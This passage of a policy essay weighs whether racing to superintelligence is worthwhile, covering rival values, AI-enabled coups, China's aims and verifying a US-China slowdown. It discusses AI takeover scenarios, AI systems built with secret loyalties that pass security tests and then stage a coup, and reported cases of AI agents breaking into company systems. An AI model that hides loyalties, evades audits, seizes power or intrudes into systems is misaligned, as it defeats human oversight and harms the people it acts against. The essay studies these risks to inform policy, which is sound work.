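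The critic would either forbid people from selling their shares or allocate only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of space to later generations. A commenter points out that people could get around the second plan by copying themselves before the next allocation. A ban on sales would also stop trades that both sides want. Even the poorest owner would live for an extraordinarily long time, so the dispute is partly about whether inequality matters when everybody has plenty. The plan in *AI 2040* relies on superintelligence to define torture and slavery precisely, and a reader asks why people shouldn't wait a little longer and let it help with the other hard moral questions too.

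Others think property rights wouldn't survive, since a superintelligence would have no more reason to respect human contracts than humans have to respect the boundaries dogs mark. Scott Alexander agrees that misaligned AI would leave people with nothing. But he suggests that AI that reliably followed its developers' published rules might keep existing law in place, because few people would have the time or power to replace it during the transition. He presents this as one possibility among several.

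If half the galaxies are nearly as good as all of them, an agreed split would remove most of the reason to race, provided each side believes the split will last. Whoever holds power a thousand years later could declare the auction unfair and shoot down the owners' probes. Sandberg also warns that nobody can enforce rules over very large distances unless the rules are in place before the settlers leave. The two powers would therefore have to agree on the terms and build them into the probes while each could still stop the other's launches.

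## How much depends on which humans win and how much on alignment

Control of every galaxy within reach is worth racing for only if the rival would use it much worse than our own side would. This is the fourth premise of the argument for racing. In the earlier calculation, r stood for the value of a rival's future when our own side's future is worth 1.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends heavily on r, the value of a future the rival controls as a fraction of the value of one our side controls. Suppose that losing control of AI has a value of zero, and that holding back leaves a 10% chance of this and otherwise the rival wins. Suppose also that if we race, our side wins as long as AI stays under control. Racing is then worthwhile only if it keeps the chance of losing control below 19% when r is 0.9, or below 55% when r is 0.5.

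### Any human rather than none

Many people who worry about AI think r is fairly high, or at least that arguing about it is a distraction. Scott Alexander gave an early, blunt version of this view in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), days after OpenAI's launch. A journalist had asked Musk and Altman whether giving AI away would help a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, and wrote that if Dr. Evil ever used a superintelligent AI, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control it at all.

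Alexander preferred to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander even considered a world ruled by Google's Larry Page. He would rather have constitutional limited government, but he thought the difference mattered far less than the likely destruction of the human race.

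If Page's rule would be far better than extinction, that shows only that r is well above 0, and it could still be 0.3. Alexander also limits his claim to a world where control is hard. If an AI could quickly become stronger than the American military and still behave well, he writes, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". So the more successful alignment research is, the more it matters who wins.

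Yudkowsky's version rests on the theory that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, people might spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". On this view, a misaligned AI would almost certainly lose something essential, while a human ruler at least starts with all the parts. Carlsmith describes people who think this way as impatiently replying "You're fighting over the poisoned banana!" when someone asks whose values AI should have.

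### Whether different rulers would come to want the same things

If any ruler with enough time and good advice would end up wanting roughly the same future, r would be close to 1. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and achieving most of that value.

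There are reasons to think the future could go well whichever humans win. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and superintelligent advisers could settle the factual parts. And a ruler millions of times richer than anyone today would run out of things to buy for himself, so even if he had only a faint wish to do good, he might spend most of what was left on it.

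MacAskill and Moorhouse find these reasons weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what to do once everybody has plenty. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. As for generosity, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion. A ruler might also never ask his advisers whether his outlook is mistaken. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and mostly ask them how to carry it out.

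Their more philosophical argument is that people may not converge on the same values whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them so strange that they avoid learning them, or learn them and don't care. If there aren't, nothing would lead different people to the same answer. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

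All this is evidence against rulers converging on the best possible future, but r can be close to 1 even if they fall far short of it. If two rulers each ended poverty and disease and left people free, r would be close to 1 for anyone who mainly wants those things, whatever the rulers did with distant galaxies.

### Whether rulers could bargain instead

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of present life, and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals easily, and might be able to make unbreakable contracts.

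Deals are harder to make when both sides want all the resources for different purposes. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Bargaining also invites threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could cancel most of the future's value, or make the future worse than extinction.

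Trade also requires more than one party with power. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would come to hold the best moral view and act on it. If ten people picked at random ruled the world, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one of them would do so. If 10,000 people shared power, the chance would be above 99.99%, and the few who held that view could bargain for what mattered most to them. Real rulers aren't a random sample, but the point still holds. Such bargaining might make it matter less who wins the race, but an outright victory would prevent it.

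### Cruel winners and misaligned machines

The case for a low r is that one ruler could make cruelty, indifference or dogma permanent. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI that seized the world would be less bad than a person who did.

The comparison is between the kind of person and the kind of AI that would actually seize power. Davidson expects the person to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). People also do evil things out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with merely strange goals would have no reason to do. But many bad people behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already had everything might treat others better.

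Davidson thinks AI starts with an advantage over humans because developers reward it for being kind and honest and can watch it constantly, whereas evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it. Something would have gone wrong in the training of an AI that took over, but its developers might have made it kind even though they failed to make it obedient. He also expects an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human could avoid those by taking an AI's advice.

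Davidson admits that newer systems learn more and more from automatically scored tasks, which reward getting things done. An AI shaped mainly by such tasks might use the future for something of little value to humans. One LessWrong commenter on his essay says that neural networks trained by trial and error routinely pick up goals their trainers never intended, and that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. Another still thought, after reading the essay, that human takeover would be better on average than AI takeover. Davidson was extrapolating from the polite chatbots of early 2025. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, which is a reason to doubt that later systems will behave like those chatbots.

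The same commenters argue about how bad a human could be. One thinks conquerors have sometimes been decent only because they needed other people's cooperation, and that a Hitler who needed nobody might have replaced more than 95% of humanity with things he liked better. Another replies that any survivors could one day recover, and that most of what people want, even to be feared, involves other people. The first answers that AI companions might satisfy those wants just as well. Nobody has ever had that much power, so there is no historical case that could settle the argument.

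If Davidson is right, the earlier calculation was wrong to treat a future run by AI as worthless. Correcting this makes racing look better, because losing control would be less bad. With the earlier odds and r at 0.8, holding back was the better choice, but racing becomes better once a future run by AI is worth more than about 0.42 times one run by our own side. However, his essay also implies that a human victory is worth less, even if the winner is someone on our own side.

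### When every winner misses most of the value

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who worry about catastrophe tend to overlook a larger loss. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future will then probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

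MacAskill compares a near-best future to a small, distant island that a ship is unlikely to reach by accident. A society could be rich, peaceful and free for its human citizens and still fall well short of that future, for instance by designing digital servants who never complain about a life that is bad for them. His estimates of how much value the future will achieve if humanity survives are personal judgments and have changed a good deal. In his 2022 book he put the figure below 1% of the potential value. He later raised it to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%.

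Even if both sides' futures would fall far short of the best possible one, r need not be close to 1, because it is the ratio of the value of the rival's future to the value of ours. If our side's future would be worth 0.10 of the best and the rival's 0.05, r is 0.5, the same as if the two futures were worth 1 and 0.5. But in the first case, at least 90% of the possible value is lost whoever wins, and victory matters less relative to other goals. Turning certain defeat into certain victory would gain 0.05, while doubling the value of our own side's future would gain 0.10.

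A narrow target can even lower r. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0.01, whichever side wins. If our side has a 10% chance of reaching the best future and the rival has a 2% chance, our side's future is worth 0.109 on average and the rival's about 0.030, so r is about 0.27. Nearly all the difference comes from our side's higher chance of reaching the best future.

MacAskill doesn't think anybody knows what the best future looks like, so he wants society to reach a state he calls "viatopia", where many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make the big decisions thoughtfully. Probably the best argument for wanting a democracy to win is that it is closer to viatopia than a dictatorship, even if most of its voters are wrong about ethics. A dictator might also choose to keep an open mind, but nobody could force him to do so.

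A future can fall far short of the best possible one without being bad. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren, because today's world with all its pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Someone who would be delighted with that world should care a great deal about whether a winner removes the pain, but has no reason to care whether the winner achieves 5% or 10% of the maximum.

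### Carlsmith's question about other people

Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's argument against AI also condemns other humans. The standard example of a misaligned AI is one that turns all available matter into paperclips. The worry about less absurd goals runs roughly like this:

1. Two sets of values can agree about everyday situations and disagree about extreme ones.
2. A superintelligent ruler would search far beyond everyday situations for whatever satisfies its values best.
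3. The result would be almost worthless by any other set of values, even a similar one.

These steps could apply to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take for that stretch, but then they go to opposite ends of the region. Similarly, almost every moral system condemns stealing from the poor, but moral systems can diverge when taken to extremes. One kind of utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while another, who cares only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the endless perfect experience that Yudkowsky considers a ruined future.

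If the argument is sound, most people are "paperclippers" to one another. Carlsmith extends the argument until you can't trust even your own future self with the universe, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. He doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that the argument's assumptions are open to question. But he points out that people who avoid the conclusion by saying that humans' values would converge on reflection haven't defended that convenient claim.

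Yudkowsky has rejected the comparison, and LessWrong commenters on Carlsmith's essay report that he called it "an extreme position to take with respect to your fellow humans". One commenter thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how similar people would turn out to be. Others discuss whether society works because most people care about each other or because selfish people gain from trade and fear getting caught. But both explanations apply to people with roughly comparable power, and Carlsmith is asking about someone who has all the power.

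He responds by shifting attention from values to the balance of power. People have never had identical goals, and they live together partly because no one has the power to impose theirs. They get by, he writes, with "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as superintelligent dictators. He adds that dividing power isn't enough, because a world divided among several bad rulers is still bad. People with good values need enough power, though not all of it, to protect what they care about.

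MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a related conclusion by asking who would agree with whom after long reflection. They consider three possibilities: almost nobody would agree with anybody, humans would agree with one another but not with AIs, or most thinking beings, including AIs, would agree. They find the second the least likely, though many people believe it, because shared human nature seems too weak to bring people to such precise agreement. Racing for the sake of national values makes sense only if Americans would agree with one another but not with the Chinese, and a shared nationality is even less likely to produce that agreement than a shared human nature.

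If almost nobody would agree with anybody, the obvious response is to seek power for yourself. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They think that person could do more good by improving the odds in a world where people can agree. This is a good reply to ordinary readers, but it is much weaker for the people who decide whether to race, because a president or the head of a leading AI company might be able to increase their power enormously.

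### How a small group could take over a democracy

"Our side" can mean a country, its government, a company or one person. The founders of OpenAI fell out over this because they feared that one of them might become a dictator. For someone in Brazil or Indonesia, neither an American nor a Chinese victory would be a victory for their own side. An American who wants their country to win because they value a democratic future is assuming that American voters will still be in charge after the race.

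*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why they might not be. With AI doing the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The report describes three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
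- The leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into their systems. Military robots might pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deploys them.
- A few senior people keep the best AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

All three depend on AI that obeys whoever controls it, so progress on controlling AI makes a coup more practical. Alexander assumed in 2015 that the government would break up any company that became too powerful, but that would not help if the plotters were in the government.

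Racing probably raises the risk of a coup at home, because haste leaves less time to look for hidden loyalties and fear of the rival is a reason to automate the army quickly. Suppose the rival would set up a dictatorship, a dictatorship is worth 0.3 whichever side it comes from, and our side's victory is worth 1 if democracy survives. With the earlier odds, racing raises our chance of victory from 50% to 80% and the chance of losing control from 10% to 20%. If our side would face a 5% risk of a coup after holding back and winning, racing is better only if the risk after racing and winning is below about 27%.

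A coup attempt could also increase the danger from AI itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. A misaligned AI could then keep the power it had seized.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to oversee the leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Some of these measures conflict with winning a race, because every additional group with access gives foreign spies another target. But a national lead protects democratic values only if power inside the nation stays divided enough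 to prevent a dictatorship there.

### Which of these disputes are moral

Some disagreement about r would remain even if everyone could foresee exactly what each winner would do. People would still disagree about whether life under a permanent dictator is better than extinction, whether a pleasant future that achieves 5% of what was possible is a success or a tragedy, and whether a government may count its own citizens' freedom for more than other people's.

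Whether absolute power makes rulers crueller or calmer, and whether people who reflect for a long time come to agree, are questions about psychology. Historians can compare how rulers behaved before and after they felt secure, and psychologists can test whether people with opposing moral views move closer together when they hear each other's best arguments. But we can learn little from either kind of evidence about someone with a superintelligence and no opponents.

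The questions about institutions are easier to investigate. Researchers can plant a secret loyalty in an AI system and see whether auditors find it. Legislators can find out how many people have access to a company's strongest internal model, who can change its instructions, and whether anyone outside the company would know if they did.

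## Whether China is racing and whether a race can be slowed by agreement

The argument for racing works only if a rival would otherwise win. If China's government is trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can, an American company that slows down makes it more likely that China will get there first. That risk is much smaller if China mainly wants to put existing AI to use, and a highly publicized American push for superintelligence might then persuade Beijing to start racing too.

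### What Chinese companies want and what the state wants

Several Chinese companies are openly aiming for AGI or beyond. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a first step toward a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. Wu's ambitions deserve to be taken as seriously as Altman's. But Wu sells cloud computing and was speaking at his company's own conference, so his speech is poor evidence of what the Chinese leadership wants.

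The Chinese state's plans are mostly about adopting AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI+ Initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare and government. It targets a "penetration rate" for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for building AGI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI work should be strongly oriented towards applications. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan refer to seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. This language is competitive, but it describes a competition to spread AI through the economy, which Ding calls a diffusion marathon.

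Some official statements and spending suggest that China is racing. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as AGI. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, so it is weak evidence of a plan to build AI that surpasses human minds. In 2025 the state set up a 60-billion-yuan AI fund and announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. Spread evenly, the larger fund comes to about $7 billion a year, roughly a fortieth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

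China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and the country's armed forces want AI for drones, targeting and command. Taiwan has good reason to worry about that. But the American military wants AI for the same purposes, and an army can want these uses of AI without expecting a single system to win every future war.

China's chip purchases may be better evidence of whether it is racing than what it publishes. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, because China is building its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the winner would take everything,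 would presumably want every good chip it could get. Accepting worse chips to gain independence makes more sense if the government expects a long contest.

Other possible explanations are that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad and that Bessent had a political interest in showing that American controls work. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. If orders for the H200 now jump, the companies were probably short of chips all along.

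Most of these documents also date from before mid-2026, when AI began to speed up its own development noticeably. Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since then, as some American ones did, and they wouldn't announce a secret project. The public record suggests that some Chinese companies are racing, but it contains little sign that the state has organised a national sprint to superintelligence.

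Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, focused on China's capabilities rather than its aims. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap. This is a good argument for export controls, but a much weaker one for American companies to go faster. The case for controls holds even if China isn't racing, because a government can change its aims quickly but needs years to build chip factories.

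### How belief in a race can create one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race to decisive advantage a dangerous fiction, has made a version of this point since 2018. In a paper that year, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. Because rivals can hear such talk, it can have these effects even if they aren't racing.

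In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The recommendation would have given a Chinese official who read it a reason to want a Chinese programme, which the commission could then have cited as proof that it was right. Export controls can have a similar effect. American officials may intend them to allow more time for safety, but Chinese officials can see them as an attempt to keep China weak for good, and Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would do little to reassure them.

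The original Manhattan Project is a closer parallel than the missile gap. In 1939 refugee physicists persuaded President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin a few months earlier. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the German effort stayed small. The Americans didn't learn how small it was until November 1944, when an intelligence mission captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

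The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the reason for his work had gone, but almost everyone else stayed and the project continued. Meanwhile, the Americans' secrecy had attracted another competitor. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were already reporting on the Allied work, so Stalin would probably have started anyway. Still, the race against Germany, which had barely entered it, helped to start another against the Soviet Union, which went on to build a bomb.

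The Americans may still have been right to start their bomb program, since nobody in Washington knew in 1942 that Germany would fail, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But learning of Germany's failure two years sooner would have been valuable.

### Amodei's plan and the September summit

The two governments had already agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University judged the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising", but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

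On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
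2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Pacing, as Amodei describes it, doesn't mean halting training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the idea, though he did not. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He expects voluntary evaluators either to end up working for the companies they inspect or to be outmatched by them. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei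 of agitating for an AI cold war.

Less than two weeks later, Xi visited the White House. On 25 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

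The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Neither side had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence in the sense used here. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new name, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still says "AI".

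### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls on their models, a separate internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This resembles the first step of Amodei's plan. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development and isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

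Trump was less enthusiastic about the plan's third step. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, contrasts his refusal with the progress at the summit a week earlier. His officials continued the talks anyway. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

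In his second essay, also published in November, Amodei asked for legislation, including "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He wanted to slow AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wanted Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. These aims are compatible if the controls slow China at least as much as his proposed limits slow America. They are harder to combine in a negotiation, because Amodei would ask China to accept limits while keeping the restrictions it resents most.

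Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the other leaders there he opposed global AI rules, and that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" but doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower pledge in 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither pledge included a way to verify compliance.

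Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. He had called a pause infeasible only weeks earlier, so he may not expect anyone to meet that condition.

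### What an agreement would have to check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI. The proposal relies on verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

Inspectors could most easily check where large numbers of chips are. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 does in practice. Then 100,000 chips would take about 29 days and draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records would reveal a site like that. But 20,000 hidden chips could finish the same run in about five months on 28 megawatts, and a cheat could pass that site off as an ordinary factory. Inspectors would therefore need to know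 where nearly all the chips are, including smuggled ones and those China makes itself.

Inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing just from knowing where it is, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, they would need access to the building and its records, or chips that keep a log of their work that the owner can't alter. Engineers have proposed such chips, but data centres don't run on them. Each country would also suspect the other's inspectors of spying, with some justification.

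Research is even harder to monitor, since it can happen on a whiteboard. If better software keeps doubling what a chip can do every six months, then in three years 20,000 hidden chips will do the work of 1.28 million today. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power, or slow research as well. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but they would surely miss some research.

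The two governments could probably now detect a very large undeclared data centre, but they couldn't confirm that a known one was obeying a speed limit, and nothing they announced in the autumn would let them check. Amodei's embedded evaluators are useful practice for such checks, but neither government has offered to let the other's evaluators into its companies.

### The case for distrust and the case for trying

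The best evidence for distrust is how governments have behaved under treaties nobody could check. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. More recently, Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama in 2015 that China wouldn't hack American companies for trade secrets. Such attacks seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Governments would be far more tempted to cheat if control of the future were at stake.

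China also has reasons to distrust the United States. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and a promise from Trump might not bind his successor. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

An agreement to slow the race could be worth trying even if neither side is trustworthy, as long as each can check that the other is complying. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for years. They were still enemies, but they could check compliance because missiles are large and easy to count. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to start designing similar checks for AI, drawing on decades of arms control between rivals.

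China's rulers also have a selfish reason to limit AI, because the Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power and so wouldn't want a machine it can't control. Talks can be useful even if they don't lead to an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials as saying that dialogue would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, a kind of source the Americans didn't have on Germany's atomic bomb programme in 1942.

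### What this does to the odds

In the earlier calculation, racing raised our side's chance of winning (q) from 0.5 to 0.8 and the chance of losing control (p) from 0.10 to 0.20. The 0.5 was for an evenly matched rival. If China's government isn't racing and its companies have fewer chips, the American side's chance of winning without racing might be above 0.5. If it is above about 0.71, racing isn't worthwhile even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control to a machine.

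That doesn't justify a long American pause. Chinese companies are only months behind, so q could fall quickly if America stopped and they didn't. The evidence is much stronger for slowing down while staying ahead than for giving up the lead.

An agreement might lower p by more than either side could alone, but China could also exploit it by cheating. Suppose p is 0.04 and q is 0.7 if both sides keep to a slowdown, while p is 0.15 and q is only 0.2 if China cheats without being caught. The table compares both cases with racing. As before, r is the value of a Chinese victory relative to an American one.

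| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both sides keep the agreement | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| China cheats undetected | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Confidence in China needed to prefer the agreement | 94% | 69% |

At r = 0, few people could honestly claim to be 94% confident that China would comply. But verification can lower the confidence needed without making China any more honest. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough for America to speed up again and still expect 0.60, the confidence needed falls to about 56%. So for someone who fears a Chinese victory most, how soon inspectors would notice a violation matters more than how sincere Xi is.
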